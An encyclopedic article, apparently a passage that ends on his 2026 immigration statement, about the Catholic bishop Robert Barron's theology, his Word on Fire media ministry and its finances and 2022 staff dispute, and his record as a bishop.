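# Robert Barron: Catholic bishop, theologian and founder of Word on Fire

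## How was Robert Barron trained, and what kind of theologian did he become?

Robert Barron (born 1959) is an American Catholic bishop and theologian, best known for his online videos and the television series *Catholicism*. He founded the non-profit media organisation Word on Fire in 2000 and has been Bishop of Winona-Rochester, in southern Minnesota, since 2022. Before he became a bishop, he taught trainee priests at a seminary for twenty-three years.

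A diocese is the territory and Catholic community that one bishop governs, and an archdiocese is a larger or senior one. An auxiliary bishop assists the bishop who governs the diocese. Barron was one in Los Angeles from 2015 to 2022. The head of a seminary is called the rector. Barron's academic subject, systematic theology, sets out Christian beliefs as a connected whole, so a claim about creation, for example, has to fit with a claim about Christ.

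### From Fenwick to Paris

Barron traces his priesthood to a lesson in his first year at Fenwick High School, a Dominican school outside Chicago. He was fourteen, and a young priest took the class through the arguments for God's existence by Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274). Those "rational demonstrations lit a fire in me", he recalled in ChurchPOP's *Bishop Robert Barron Says Saint Thomas Aquinas Is a Personal Hero*. According to the Fenwick theology teacher John Paulett, in *Death to Self*, Barron was drawn to the argument from contingency, which holds that things that depend on something else for their existence cannot explain themselves, so there must be a first cause that depends on nothing. Barron has worked ever since within Thomism, the philosophy and theology that follow Aquinas, though he reads Aquinas in a way some Thomists would find odd.

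He moved to Benet Academy, a Benedictine school, and graduated in 1977. He then spent a year at the University of Notre Dame and a year at Mundelein Seminary, which trains priests for the Archdiocese of Chicago. He won a place, open to Mundelein students, to study philosophy in Washington. The Catholic University of America's *Bishop Robert Barron* lists a Bachelor of Philosophy in 1981 and a Master of Philosophy in 1982. His master's thesis was on Karl Marx's political philosophy. He was still lecturing on Marx four decades later. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Barron (2023) explained how Marx placed religion, art and politics in a "superstructure" that protects the economic order beneath it.

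Two priests at the university influenced him more than Marx did. John Wippel taught him Aquinas's metaphysics. Robert Sokolowski taught phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience, and gave him the idea of God that underlies most of his later theology.

Barron returned to Mundelein for four years of theology and read most of the work of Karl Rahner (1904–1984), the German Jesuit whose thought then dominated Catholic seminaries. Rahner thought every human being experiences a reaching beyond oneself towards mystery, and he interpreted doctrine starting from that experience. For his licentiate, the degree below a doctorate, Barron wrote a thesis on Rahner's reading of the Council of Chalcedon, which in 451 defined Christ as fully divine and fully human. Cardinal Joseph Bernardin ordained him a priest for Chicago in May 1986. Barron spent three years as a parish priest in Park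 Ridge, Illinois, and left for France in 1989.

Barron turned away from Rahner in Paris. Matthew Levering (2023), in *The Theology of Robert Barron*, describes how Barron, then a young priest, bought a French copy of *Mysterium Paschale* by the Swiss theologian Hans Urs von Balthasar (1905–1988) and found in it a method opposite to the one he knew. Balthasar started from God's breaking into history in Christ and judged human experience by that event. Levering is Barron's friend and former colleague, and Word on Fire published his book, so his praise needs discounting. He bases his account of who taught Barron what largely on Barron's own essays.

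Barron's doctoral adviser, a Jesuit named Michel Corbin, thought Aquinas had lost much of Christianity's scriptural force by translating it into the language of Aristotle. Barron's dissertation reads like a reply. It interprets *De potentia*, a set of academic disputations in which Aquinas discusses God's power and the creation of the world, with the help of the 1925 *Dogmatik* by Paul Tillich, a German Protestant theologian. In Aquinas's account, God creates from nothing, so a creature has no existence of its own and its being consists in a relation of dependence. Barron read this metaphysics through Tillich as advice on how to live. In the 516-page *A Study of the De potentia of Thomas Aquinas*, Barron (1993) argued that Aquinas was encouraging creatures to be purely receptive, as Christ was, which is why he put the phrase "Creation as Discipleship" in the title.

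Barron received his doctorate from the Institut Catholique de Paris in 1992 and joined the Mundelein faculty the same year. In 2008 he became the first holder of a chair in faith and culture named after his mentor, Cardinal Francis George, the Archbishop of Chicago. George made him rector of the seminary in 2012, and he held the post until 2015, when Pope Francis sent him to Los Angeles.

Catholic University of America's *Bishop Robert Barron is Catholic University's 2025 Commencement Speaker* (2025) states that he studied at the Pontifical University of St. Thomas Aquinas in Rome, usually called the Angelicum, before his ordination. This is almost certainly a mistake. His official biography, the Diocese of Winona-Rochester's *Bishop Robert Barron*, lists him only as a visiting professor there, and a 2012 biography from the Archdiocese of Milwaukee dates the visit to 2007. The years before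 his ordination in 1986 also leave no obvious gap for a stay in Rome. His doctorate from the Angelicum is an honorary one, which he received in March 2019 before about 800 people, according to the university's *One of the Largest Celebrations of Our Patronal Feast* (2019).

### A God who does not compete

Barron took from Sokolowski the claim that God is not a kind of thing at all. In *Bishop Robert Barron Shares "the Pearl of Great Price"*, his commencement address at the Catholic University of America, Barron (2025) called Sokolowski his greatest teacher and named this "master idea" the non-competitive transcendence of God.

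On this view God is being itself, which Aquinas called *ipsum esse*, rather than one being among others, and everything else exists by sharing in it. Beings of the same order can get in each other's way. If one person carries a whole load, for example, another carries none of it. But God gives creatures their existence and powers and is not of their order, so more action by God does not leave less for them to do. Daniel Sheridan's notice in Catholic Books Review highlights a comparison Barron borrows from the English Dominican Herbert McCabe. A song depends on the singer at every moment but is still really different from the singer.

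Barron's main evidence that divinity and humanity are not rivals is the Incarnation. If they were, God could become human only by giving up some divinity or displacing the human being. The Council of Chalcedon denied both. In the Gospel of John, the same Jesus weeps for his dead friend Lazarus and then raises him. Sokolowski liked to contrast the Incarnation with the ancient myths, in which gods who enter the human world tend to wreck it.

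Barron relies heavily on this idea in his arguments with atheists. In his 2023 talk he summarised Jean-Paul Sartre's case as a syllogism: if God exists, I cannot be free; I am free; therefore God does not exist. The first premise holds only if God is a rival power, and Barron thinks it is a mistake to see God that way. He made much the same point in an address to the Dominican House of Studies in Washington. The Dominican Friars' summary, *Thomas Aquinas and the New Evangelization*, reports him as saying that treating God as one more cause inside the world is an obstacle to evangelisation, or spreading the Christian message so that people come to believe it.

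This is a strong answer to the metaphysical half of Sartre's complaint, but it is less clear that it answers the moral half. In the same commencement address, Barron said that God wants human beings to flourish in every way but reserves the right to be the criterion of good and evil, which is the right Sartre wanted. The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns whether people are free enough if they cannot set their own values.

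### Christ as the starting point

Barron worked the idea out at length in *The Priority of Christ* (2007), a book of twenty chapters that William Portier, in Commonweal's *Way Ahead*, called his magnum opus. Barron rejects two routes that modern theologians have taken to Jesus. Friedrich Schleiermacher, Tillich and Rahner made him the symbol of a religious experience open to everybody. Hans Küng and Edward Schillebeeckx went looking for the historical figure behind the Gospels. Barron's complaint is that both parties arrive with a measure already in hand and then see how Jesus fits it. If Christ is the Logos, the divine reason through whom everything exists, no higher measure is available. Notions such as reason, freedom and justice have to be rethought in his light. (Rahner and Tillich, whom he had studied so closely for his two theses, now stand among the people he is arguing against.)

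Theologians call this approach "postliberal", a label that comes from the Lutheran George Lindbeck and his circle at Yale. They refused to translate Christian belief into supposedly wider categories and insisted on its own stories and practices. Barron therefore spends much of the book on scenes from the Gospels, and he ends by presenting ethics through four lives: Edith Stein for courage, Thérèse of Lisieux for prudence, Katharine Drexel for justice and Teresa of Calcutta for temperance.

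An obvious worry is fideism, the view that faith neither needs nor can use support from reason. If nothing outside Christ can test a claim about Christ, an outsider may see no reason to listen. Barron wants to avoid fideism. In Rome in 2019, he said that faith is in continuity with the best of human reason (Crux, *Barron says Aquinas offers remedy to polarization, rise of nones*, 2019). His model is again Aquinas, who took Aristotle seriously because he believed that all truth comes from the Word. Barron reads the *Summa*, Aquinas's systematic work, alongside Aquinas's commentary on John's Gospel, and argues that the philosophy in the first is never separate from the theology in the second.

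That may well be right about Aquinas, but it does not fully answer the worry. The arguments for a first cause that Barron heard at Fenwick assumed nothing about Christ, so a reader can accept them and still be far from believing the Gospel. Barron seems to want both the public argument and the priority of Christ, though *The Priority of Christ* gives much more attention to the second.

Portier thought that "something like" Barron's postliberal Catholicism was the way ahead, but he had several complaints. Barron blames two Franciscans, John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham, for putting God and creatures under one "metaphysical canopy", and so for the modern suspicion that God threatens human freedom. Portier doubted that two friars could be responsible for so much of European history, and objected that Barron didn't mention the Hundred Years War, the plague or the Great Western Schism. The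 general point is fair, though the Schism began in 1378, some three decades after Ockham died, so it can only help explain how his ideas fared. Portier also found the treatment of Rahner too quick, and noticed that the four model lives all belong to women under religious vows, which is a strange selection for a church that calls everyone to holiness.

### “Beige Catholicism”

Barron was six when the Second Vatican Council (1962–1965) ended, and he grew up as Catholics argued over what it had meant. Liberal Catholics appealed to the Council's spirit and often set aside what its documents said, while traditionalists blamed the Council for the Church's decline. From the mid-1990s Barron told both sides that they were arguing about the wrong thing. The subtitle of his 2004 collection *Bridging the Great Divide* describes him as a "post-liberal, post-conservative, evangelical Catholic".

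His best-known phrase from those years is "beige Catholicism", from a 2000 essay. He meant a faith that had blended into the surrounding culture until nothing about it could surprise or offend anyone, and he blamed it for a generation of Catholics who had never learned what their Church teaches. His criticism applies mostly to liberals, but he did not propose a return to the Church of the 1950s, and he thought restorationists had also failed to meet the challenge of Christ and the Council. Levering connects this with the Methodist ethicist Stanley Hauerwas, from whom Barron learned that the Gospel cannot be judged by either the liberal or the conservative picture of America.

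This diagnosis is attractive but hard to test. Levering cites the continuing losses of Protestant denominations that "modernized" long ago as proof that accommodation does not keep people in church. Those losses are evidence against accommodation, but they do not show that a more colourful and demanding Catholicism would have kept those who left.

### May one hope that all are saved?

The most persistent dispute over Barron's theology is about hell, and his critics on this point are mainly Catholics who share most of his other views. Balthasar argued in *Dare We Hope “That All Men Be Saved”?* that Christians may hope that no human beings are in hell. Barron wrote a foreword to the book and has defended its main thesis for years.

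Barron accepts the Catholic doctrine that hell exists, that it is eternal and that anyone may end there. He also accepts the Church's condemnation of universalism, the claim to know that everyone will be saved. Word on Fire's *“Dare We Hope?” Resource Page* explains that when he calls the hope for everyone's salvation "reasonable", he means that it has good grounds, namely the cross, the Resurrection and God's mercy. He is not estimating its probability. By "hope" he means a desire joined to love, and he does not expect that all will be saved. When asked on the page whether there are people in hell, he answers that he does not know but hopes not.

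Balthasar noted that some biblical texts foresee two outcomes, as when Jesus separates the sheep from the goats in Matthew 25, while others speak of everyone, as when Jesus promises in John 12 to draw all people to himself. He refused to combine them into one prediction, and held that the second group at least rules out certainty that many are lost. He added that the Church prays for the salvation of all, which would make no sense if it knew the prayer must fail. He also quoted with approval Edith Stein's remark that a soul's permanent refusal of grace can become "infinitely improbable". Barron finds this one claim too strong, as does Larry Chapp, a Balthasar scholar who otherwise defends the hope, in *Universalism, Balthasar, the Massa Damnata, and the Question of Evangelization* (Gaudium et Spes 22).

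The fullest Catholic objection came from Ralph Martin, a theologian at Sacred Heart Seminary in Detroit, in *Will Many Be Saved?* (2012). Martin argued that Catholics since the Council have assumed nearly everyone goes to heaven, and that this assumption has drained the energy from missionary work. He also accused Balthasar's and Rahner's followers of quoting only half of section 16 of *Lumen Gentium*, the Council's document on the Church. The section teaches that non-Christians who follow their conscience can be saved, but it then warns that "very often" people are deceived and exchange the truth of God for a lie. Monsignor Charles Pope, a Washington pastor, welcomed the book in the Archdiocese of Washington's *Hurts and Hopes Regarding the Recent Debates on Hell* (2012). He called the idea that very few are lost unbiblical and contrary to almost all Christian tradition until about fifty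 years earlier.

Barron replied in a column that December. He conceded that Martin had made good points against both theologians, and that Augustine and Aquinas had both believed that most people are damned. But he thought a footnote fatally undermined the book. In his 2007 encyclical (a formal teaching letter) *Spe Salvi*, Pope Benedict XVI had written that the great majority of people keep some inner openness to God, and Barron took him to mean that they reach heaven after purification. Martin had classed this among papal "remarks" in need of clarification. Barron compared this to a liberal theologian dismissing Paul VI's ban on artificial contraception.

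The comparison is effective, but the column doesn't prove as much as Barron needs. Benedict introduced his sentence with "we may suppose", so he was probably not trying to settle the question. On Barron's own summary of the encyclical, a relative handful of truly wicked people do go to hell. This counts against a crowded hell, but it doesn't support the hope for an empty one and may even weaken it. Barron's position has better support in the fact that the Church has never declared any particular person damned. Cardinal Avery Dulles, an American Jesuit theologian, also judged Balthasar's view orthodox, but that judgment depends on reading Jesus's sayings about hell as warnings rather than predictions.

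In Renewal Ministries' *Reply to Dr. Larry Chapp*, Martin guesses that many will be saved and many lost, in proportions known only to God. He and Barron still disagree, mainly about the practical question of whether telling people they may hope for everyone's salvation makes them careless. Crisis Magazine's *The Theological Illiteracy of Dare We Hope* argues that it does, because "dare" and "hope" are elastic words and listeners will hear a promise in them. Barron answers that God works through human agents, so missionaries' preaching may be how everyone is saved. Nicholas Healy's scholarly response to Martin, *Vatican II and the Catholicity of Salvation*, also denies that the hope makes mission less urgent.

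Word on Fire cites its own activity as evidence that the hope does not weaken zeal. However, one energetic ministry cannot show what ordinary parishioners conclude, and nobody in the exchange has produced figures that would. The organisation grants that whether a permissible view is true and whether it is prudent to promote it are separate questions.

Later arguments have made Barron look more cautious. David Bentley Hart, an Eastern Orthodox theologian, argued in 2019 that all will certainly be saved, and some Catholic scholars now defend this "hard" universalism. Catholic News Service's *Raising hell* (2025) distinguishes Barron from them as someone who hopes all will be saved but does not claim to know it. Pope Francis took roughly the same position in 2024, when he told Italian television that he liked to think of hell as empty, but that this was only his own thought and not dogma.

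## How did Word on Fire grow from radio sermons into an international media organisation?

In the late 1990s Barron, then a seminary professor, complained over lunch to Wayne Prist, a Chicago priest, that Catholics had fallen behind Protestants in using radio and television. Prist asked what he was doing about it. Barron told the story in an October 2025 conference talk with Father Steve Grunow, Word on Fire's chief executive, released as *The Early Days w/ Bishop Barron & Fr. Steve (pt. 1)* (Word on Fire, 2026). After the lunch he asked WGN, a large Chicago radio station, what a sermon programme would cost. The station offered him 5.15 on Sunday mornings for $50,000. The parishioners of Sacred Heart in Hubbard Woods, where he helped out, laughed at the figure but gave him the money.

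Word on Fire also tells a grander story about its origin. In this account, Pope John Paul II asked Cardinal George in Rome what he was doing to evangelise the culture. George had no answer and passed the question to Barron. When Barron asked what he meant, the cardinal replied, "I don't know, but I want you to do it!" This story is compatible with the other one, since Barron needed both permission and money.

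Sources differ on when Barron started in radio. Kearns's (2026) profile for The Free Press, *Two Drinks with. . . America's Most Media-Savvy Bishop*, says the late 1990s, but Word on Fire's official timeline, *Looking Back on 25 Years*, dates the first sermon to 31 December 2000. George introduced that broadcast, and Barron took five minutes to announce the name "Word on Fire" and explain that his ultimate goal was conversion.

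A website followed in October 2001. A friend had suggested putting the recordings online, and Barron had asked him what a website was. People could now hear the sermons outside Chicago and at times other than 5.15 in the morning. But Word on Fire stayed small for years and became a legal non-profit only in November 2007.

### YouTube and the commenters

Barron posted his first YouTube video in February 2007, when the site was mostly known for clips of things like cats falling off roofs. He reviewed *The Departed*, Martin Scorsese's film about gangsters and police in Boston, and remembers being thrilled when the video reached 300 views.

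Grunow says they chose a film because Catholics already made plenty of material for other Catholics, and he wanted something that people outside the Church might be looking for anyway. The comments came as a surprise, with 90 per cent of them, by Barron's estimate, attacking God, the Church or him. He began to answer them, found that people enjoyed watching an exchange of ideas, and kept posting.

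He also still worked in older media, and in October 2010 the cable channel WGN America began showing his weekly half-hour programme. By then he had been filming a much larger project for two years.

### The *Catholicism* series

As a teenager Barron had watched *Civilisation*, the art historian Kenneth Clark's television history of Western art and ideas, and he had long wanted to make a similar series about his Church. When his board asked him in the mid-2000s to name his dream project, he described the series and said he would need millions of dollars and the archbishop's permission. Board members went to see George, who agreed to release Barron from some of his seminary work.

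Raising the money was harder. Barron has put the budget at about $3 million, though he also recalls telling the first potential donors that it might cost five or six million. He went from house to house asking for donations. Filming began in 2008, the economy collapsed that autumn, and some donors withdrew their pledges. After that, whenever the team had about $300,000, a handful of people flew to the next location with a camera small enough for the overhead locker. They eventually filmed in 16 countries.

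The first of the ten episodes is about Jesus and the claim that God became man in him. The second covers his teaching, and the third turns to arguments for God's existence. Later episodes cover Mary, the apostles Peter and Paul, the Church, the Mass, the saints and prayer, and the series ends with hell, purgatory and heaven. Barron reversed the conventional order of apologetics, which starts with God's existence and works towards Christ, and his choice fits his book *The Priority of Christ*. People had also urged him to cover birth control and sexual morality, but he refused because he thought the Church had spent too long bickering with itself.

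Barron wanted the series on public television because he thought that would mark it as serious. Stations began showing it in October 2011. Some viewers objected, and Michael Getler, the ombudsman of the public broadcaster PBS, explained that individual stations had chosen to show the series and that PBS had neither paid for it nor distributed it. People sometimes call it "a PBS series", which is a little misleading.

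The papal biographer George Weigel, Cardinal Timothy Dolan of New York and Cardinal George praised the series. All three were sympathetic to the project, and Cardinal George had made it possible, so their praise is weak evidence of how others received it. There is better evidence of its success among Catholics. In a 2022 article otherwise full of complaints about the organisation, the Catholic news site The Pillar called the series "wildly popular" and noted that many people credited it with engaging them in the faith.

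The most important business decision came afterwards, when Word on Fire sold the series directly instead of handing it to a distributor. Barron had no distribution plan and says he did not know what one was. The decision was based on Grunow's view that screens were replacing textbooks and that parishes would use the series to teach. The proceeds paid for the next stage of growth.

### Books, podcasts and an institute

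A second series, *The Pivotal Players*, reached public television in September 2016 with portraits of figures such as Francis of Assisi and Michelangelo. Films on the Mass, the sacraments and the creed followed between 2018 and 2021. A weekly podcast, *The Word on Fire Show*, started in December 2015. The publisher Brandon Vogt interviewed Barron in most of the early episodes, and the theologian Matthew Petrusek took over as host in 2024. The podcast had reached episode 528 by February 2026.

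Word on Fire began publishing in March 2015 with a collection of Barron's essays. The publishing business grew to include several imprints and a multi-volume illustrated Bible. In the year to June 2024, it published 32 books, twice as many as the year before, and sold 706,000 copies of *This Is My Body*, a book on the Eucharist. It also had 27,000 monthly subscribers to its edition of the Liturgy of the Hours, the Church's daily cycle of prayers.

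The Word on Fire Institute, founded in 2018, trains lay people to evangelise. It has more than 27,000 members and 54 online courses. It also runs a master's degree with The Catholic University of America, which expected at most 50 students in the first year and enrolled 88. Barron compares the Institute to the lay branches of the Franciscans and Dominicans, except that he started with the laity and hopes to add friars later.

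Word on Fire announced an expansion to the United Kingdom in September 2023. But it is international mainly in its audience, and it reported no foreign office on its American tax return for the year to June 2024.

### Beauty first, then argument

Barron takes his method from Balthasar. Philosophers in the Catholic tradition speak of the true, the good and the beautiful as features of everything that exists. Balthasar thought people normally notice the beautiful first, and then ask whether it is true and whether it should change how they live. Barron thinks this order suits a culture in which people resent being told what to believe or how to behave. So in *Catholicism* he shows viewers the Sistine Chapel, or Mother Teresa's sisters at work, before he argues for anything.

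Barron also uses commentary on popular films to make a case for Christianity to viewers who came for a review. In *The Hunger Games* (2012), a dictatorship forces teenagers to kill one another on television. Barron links this to the French thinker René Girard, who held that societies keep the peace by uniting against a victim. He argues that the story of the crucified Jesus exposed this habit by taking the victim's side, and that a society which forgets the story may go back to sacrificing people.

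The last step is the weakest. Christian societies also found plenty of scapegoats, and a secular viewer can side with the victims without any help from the Gospel. Girard would answer that the viewer's sympathy is itself a Christian inheritance, which is interesting but very hard to prove. Beauty also has limits as a starting point, since millions of tourists admire the Sistine Chapel every year and leave with their beliefs unchanged. Barron claims only that beauty gets people's attention without threatening them.

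### Talking to unbelievers

In July 2017 Barron spoke by video to Catholic leaders in Orlando about the "nones", people who report no religious affiliation. Catholic World Report's *Bishop Robert Barron’s six tips for evangelizing the “nones”* (2017) reports that he named three challenges for Catholic evangelists. One was scientism, the view that only scientific knowledge is worth having. Barron argued that it refutes itself, because no experiment could show it to be true. Another was an apathy he saw especially among the young, which he called the culture of "meh". Borrowing an image from John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century English cardinal, he compared objective truth and value to the banks that give a river its energy. Without them, the river spreads into a lazy lake.

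Barron's argument against scientism works against the view as he defined it. But many unbelievers hold the weaker view that science has the best record of any way of finding things out, and that claims about God lack comparable support. That view doesn't refute itself, so Barron needs a positive argument to answer it.

Later that year he spoke on the same subject to a more academic audience in "Evangelizing the Nones", the annual Erasmus Lecture of the religious magazine First Things. In September 2017 he had also spoken at Facebook's headquarters about how to have a religious argument, complaining that people on social media constantly fight about religion but seldom argue about it. At Google in March 2018 he argued that religion opens the mind, contrary to the common suspicion that it closes it. The two talks became a short book, *Arguing Religion* (2018), which he discussed with more than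 200 Amazon employees in Seattle the following January.

These talks are short and prepared, but on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* in 2022 Barron had hours to talk. Fridman, a computer scientist, opened by asking who God is. Barron began with Aquinas's abstract formula that in God essence and existence coincide, and admitted that it sounded a bit like a Zen koan. He then compared God's relation to the world with Tolkien's relation to his novels. Tolkien is responsible for every character and plot but cannot be found as a character in the story. When the conversation turned to whether people inside a book could know its author, Barron answered with Augustine's remark that God is closer to us than we are to ourselves.

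Later Fridman asked about the seven deadly sins. Barron chose pride as the worst and described Dante's Satan, stuck in ice and beating his wings, which only makes everyone around him colder. As an example of pride, he cited his own temptation to turn the interview into "the Bishop Barron moment".

He is very good at this, and the format suits him because he can switch from an abstraction to an image when the abstraction stops working. It also leaves some of his arguments unchallenged, since Fridman, who called him one of the greatest religious communicators he had ever come across, was not trying to cross-examine him. Barron said that Bertrand Russell's comparison of God to a china teapot orbiting the sun mistakes God for an object among other objects. That explains why no telescope will find God, but Russell's point was about who has to supply the evidence, and it applies equally to a God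 who stands outside the universe as an author stands outside a story. The Tolkien comparison has a further problem, because Tolkien's characters can do only what he has written for them, and Barron believes that human beings are free.

Barron values such conversations partly for the audiences they bring. He has told the psychologist Jordan Peterson that his name suits him, because he is like a River Jordan that many people cross on their way to religion.

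### Who runs it and who pays

Grunow, a priest of the Archdiocese of Chicago, has worked with Barron from the beginning and is Word on Fire's chief executive and executive producer. He and Barron are the only priests on a staff of about 85. The board had 11 voting members in the year to June 2024, eight of them independent, according to the tax return reproduced by Siviq, a website that publishes non-profits' filings. Barron and his brother John sit on the board and its executive committee. John Barron also directs fundraising, for about $184,000 a year in pay and benefits. The bishop received $59,178 and Grunow about $105,000, neither of which is a large sum for an organisation of this size.

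| Year to June | Revenue ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| 2020 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| 2021 | 17.2 | 25.9 |
| 2022 | 13.9 | 27.4 |
| 2023 | 21.6 | 35.8 |
| 2024 | 26.9 | 46.0 |

Most of these figures come from Siviq, but the 2023 revenue comes from Cause IQ, a similar service. Revenue grew about sevenfold in six years. In 2024, Word on Fire received $12.5 million in gifts, $7.4 million in programme fees, and $6.2 million, after costs, from sales of books and other goods. It spent $19.2 million that year and kept the rest, adding to reserves that now exceed two years of spending.

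Excellence in Giving, a firm that advises donors, counts 49,497 donors to Word on Fire and calculates that the organisation spends 22 cents to raise each dollar. Institutional grants are a smaller source of funding. Grantable's *Word on Fire Catholic Ministries* lists $8.3 million from 67 grantmakers between 2019 and 2025, including $1.2 million from the John Templeton Foundation. The largest source listed, the National Christian Charitable Foundation, manages accounts for individual donors, so its name reveals little about who chose to give.

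### What the audience figures mean

When Barron was a seminary rector, between 2012 and 2015, his publisher said his YouTube videos had more than nine million views. By October 2025 he put the total at nearly 250 million. His channel passed one million subscribers in February 2024. In July 2026 Kearns reported that Word on Fire had more than two million YouTube subscribers, 3.1 million Facebook followers and over 500,000 subscribers to its daily Gospel email.

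Adding these numbers together would overstate Barron's audience, because the same person may follow him on three platforms and read the email. A view may last only a few seconds. Word on Fire also pays for some of its reach, and spent $2.7 million on advertising in the year to June 2024. The figures still show that a large number of people choose to hear regularly from a Catholic bishop, which is unusual.

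Audience figures provide very little evidence about conversions or church attendance. That evidence comes mostly from personal testimony. Barron likes to tell of a woman who searched online for the actor Charlie Sheen, then moved on to his father Martin, to Archbishop Fulton Sheen, from whom Martin took his stage name, to Catholic preaching and finally to Barron's videos. She later joined the Church. There is no reason to doubt such stories, and there may be thousands of them. But people who drifted away, or who watched for years and never went to Mass, have no reason to write in. A diocese could learn more by asking every new Catholic what had influenced them and checking a few years later whether they still attended Mass.

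### The dispute of 2022

Word on Fire's worst public crisis concerned its management. In August 2021 four women, none of them employees, accused a senior producer of sexual misconduct in his private life. He denied it through a lawyer. An outside law firm found it "more likely than not" that some of his advances had been unwelcome, though it called the evidence "at times quite mixed". Word on Fire dismissed him that October. The Catholic writer Chris Damian made the case public in a blog post the following spring, and by then many of the complaints were about how the leadership had behaved.

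*Multiple resignations at Bishop Barron's Word on Fire* (Fraga and Morson, 2022) reported that at least six employees had resigned. Staff said Grunow had threatened to fire anyone who discussed the case, and some described a "boys' club". At a staff meeting Barron had named one of the women. Jackie and Bobby Angel, well-known speakers who worked for the Institute, left in May 2022. In their resignation letter, which The Pillar's *Resigning employees call for change* quotes at length, they complained of a board without term limits, no proper human resources department and a habit of protecting "the Brand" at all costs. They also objected that Grunow acted as confessor to people he employed.

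Word on Fire rejected most of this. A spokesman called talk of a culture of hostility "simply absurd" and said that Grunow had been following legal advice to keep the investigation confidential. He also said that women had twice raised workplace concerns with human resources, and that the organisation had acted swiftly both times. Word on Fire insisted that a sub-committee of the board, and not Barron, had handled the case. This is hard to reconcile with the transcript of the staff meeting obtained by The Pillar, in which Barron said the dismissal had his "strong recommendation". He may have recommended it without having a vote, but then the public statement left out his recommendation, which was relevant.

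Barron also had defenders, inside and outside the organisation. *Word on Fire and the limits of canon law* reports that some observers thought he had followed the protocol, that the man had lost his job, and that quarrels at work did not amount to a major scandal. They have a point about the dismissal itself. The employees' broader complaint, that a small ministry had grown quickly without adequate management, is also believable, because so many of them made it independently. One told The Pillar that Barron was "a gifted priest and prophet, but not good at leading an organization". Grunow went on leave during the dispute and later returned as chief executive.

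### One man's ministry

The dependence on Barron was deliberate. Grunow thought that Church offices for evangelisation achieved little because they lacked an evangelist, and he took the Protestant preacher Billy Graham as his model. Word on Fire's mission statement still describes it as supporting "the work of Bishop Robert Barron". The arrangement gives the organisation a clear voice, but its reputation and Barron's depend on each other, and he turned 67 in November 2026.

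Barron worries about this himself, and his example is Fulton Sheen (1895–1979), who presented *Life Is Worth Living* on American network television from 1952 to 1957. In an interview reported by Matt (2026), in *Ahead of Beatification, Bishop Barron Reflects on Archbishop Fulton Sheen’s Legacy*, Barron called Sheen "the greatest preacher in the history of our country". People have compared the two men for years. Both taught philosophy or theology before they became famous, and both assumed that a general audience could follow an argument.

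Sheen's audience was larger than Barron's. Estimates of his weekly audience range from about 10 million to 30 million, at a time when viewers had only a few channels. Barron's YouTube videos have had 250 million views since 2007, or roughly 13 million a year, which is within the range of estimates for Sheen's audience in a single week. Word on Fire calls Barron's WGN America programme the first regular commercial television show hosted by a priest since Sheen's. The claim covers only commercial television. The Catholic network EWTN, which the nun Mother Angelica founded in 1981, had already been broadcasting for decades, and Barron himself had appeared on it.

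Sheen left no organisation to carry on his work, and Barron wants to avoid that. In Word on Fire's *The Early Days w/ Bishop Barron & Fr. Steve (pt. 2)* (2026), he describes his plan for a religious order of priests who would preach and use the media as he has. He has written a rule for it, and the Vatican has given what his interviewer called "initial tacit approval". He wants to start with men who are already priests, because training new ones would take seven to nine years. Each would need his bishop's permission to leave, and Barron understands why bishops hesitate to give up some of their best men. He hopes to begin with two or three.

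## What has he done as a bishop, and why is he criticised from both left and right?

Pope Francis named Barron an auxiliary bishop of Los Angeles on 21 July 2015, and he was ordained a bishop in September. Los Angeles is the largest archdiocese in the United States, with more than four million Catholics, and each of its five regions has its own auxiliary. Barron looked after Santa Barbara and Ventura counties. He mainly visited parishes, confirmed teenagers and supported priests, while Archbishop José Gomez made the major decisions.

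He also worked for the American bishops as a group. His 2017 talk on the "nones" was the closing keynote of a national convocation of Catholic leaders (Barron, 2017), and he later chaired the bishops' committee on evangelisation.

### A diocese in southern Minnesota

Francis appointed Barron the ninth Bishop of Winona-Rochester on 2 June 2022, and he took office on 29 July. In a statement published by the diocese, Barron wrote that his "fondest hope" was to be a good spiritual father to the Catholics of southern Minnesota.

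The diocese has about 114,000 Catholics, fewer than a fifth of the local population, in 98 parishes. It covers 20 counties, an area slightly larger than Belgium. It has four Catholic high schools and a seminary in Winona, so Barron, a former seminary rector, is again responsible for future priests. Before he took over, the diocese had filed for bankruptcy in 2018, facing 121 lawsuits over sexual abuse by priests, and had agreed in 2021 to pay $21.5 million to 145 victims.

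Barron's clearest administrative decision came in November 2022, when he announced that the diocese would move its headquarters from Winona to Rochester and build a new pastoral centre there. Rochester is a much larger city and home to the Mayo Clinic. Word on Fire has moved there too, so both his jobs are now based in the same city. Also in November 2022, he reconsecrated Rochester's Calvary Cemetery, which vandals had damaged on Halloween. Catholic World Report covered the rite.

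These decisions have had little effect on his reputation outside Minnesota. Arguments about Barron as a bishop are nearly always about the Trump administration or how the Church should treat people who do not share its faith.

### The Religious Liberty Commission

President Trump created the Religious Liberty Commission by executive order on 1 May 2025 and appointed Barron to it. The commission was to identify threats to religious liberty, recommend policy changes and promote awareness of religious freedom and pluralism, according to The Catholic Herald's *Bishop Barron says Trump ‘owes the Pope an apology’* (2026). It could advise the White House but not make rules. Trump chose Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor of Texas, as chair, and Ben Carson, a member of his first cabinet, as vice chair. The other members included Cardinal Timothy Dolan, the evangelist Franklin Graham and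 the television host Phil McGraw.

Barron said his task was to apply Catholic social teaching to public policy. The term covers the Church's principles for economic and political life, such as human dignity and the common good. His model was Father Theodore Hesburgh, president of the University of Notre Dame from 1952 to 1987.

Hesburgh is a demanding model. He joined the federal Civil Rights Commission when it began in 1957 and served under presidents of both parties. He left in 1972, when the Nixon White House demanded his resignation after he criticised its civil rights record.

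Critics object that membership in the commission is partisan. The choice of chair and vice chair supports this objection, as does Trump's use of the commission's public hearings. At one in September 2025, he announced that his Department of Education would issue new guidance on prayer in public schools. A bishop on such a body lends it some of his credibility, whatever he says in its meetings. Barron replied to this criticism in September 2026 on the Catholic television network EWTN, and Catholic World Report's *From proselytism to politics* (2026) describes him as defending a nonpartisan advisory role.

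Barron is right that advising a government is different from joining its party. But Hesburgh earned his reputation for independence by what he was willing to say publicly about the presidents he served, and Barron's record on that is mixed.

### Immigration

Early in 2026, federal immigration agents carried out a large enforcement operation in Minneapolis and St Paul, just north of Barron's diocese, and residents protested. In a statement calling for calm, Barron asked protesters and politicians to stop "stirring up resentment" against law enforcement officers. He also accepted that immigrants with jobs and families should not be a priority for the authorities.

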